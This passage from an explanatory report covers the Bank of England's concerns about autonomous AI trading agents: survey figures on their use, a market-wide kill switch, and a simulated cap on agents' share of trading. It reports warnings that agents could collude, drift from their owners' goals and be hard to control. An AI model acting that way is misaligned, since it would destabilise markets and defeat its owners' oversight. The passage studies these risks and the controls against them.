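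Later that month, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, gave a speech on the subject titled *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. She said agents that responded in similar ways to the same events could make markets more volatile, especially if their goals drifted from what their owners intended. She also doubted that a human could realistically approve everything an agent does. A news report carried by Euronext describes the speech as a potential shift, after years of the Bank insisting that existing rules were sufficient.

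The warnings had become sharper by November 2026, when Hall said that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The Bank's report later that month cited recent incidents as evidence that agents are hard to control, both individually and in groups. It also warned that financial firms were becoming more dependent on the same technologies and providers.

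Even so, the Financial Policy Committee thinks the use of agents in the most important financial functions is still limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). In a survey the Bank and the FCA published in October, 80% of the firms that answered in full used agents to support human decisions, some 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures are shares of firms, so they don't show how much of the market agents control.

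Breeden also raised the idea of a *kill switch*, which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She presented it as something for the simulations to explore, along with building public policy goals into the agents, and not yet as a proposal with specific rules.

A switch that stopped everyone from trading would be much like existing stock exchange halts. One that stopped only AI agents would be more precise, but it could also remove buyers when the market most needed them, as happened when market makers shut off their programs in 2010. It would also have to distinguish agents from people. Business Quarter reports that firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. Without such records, nobody could switch off one faulty model and leave the others running.

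Kohli's cap on agents' trading is a milder version of the same idea. It takes effect when the agents' combined orders reach 20% of a day's trading and then limits them to 10%. Used alone, it was active on about 15% of days, far too often for an emergency measure. When the agents also traded more slowly and had different risk settings, it was active on only 0.7% of days, or about two days a year.
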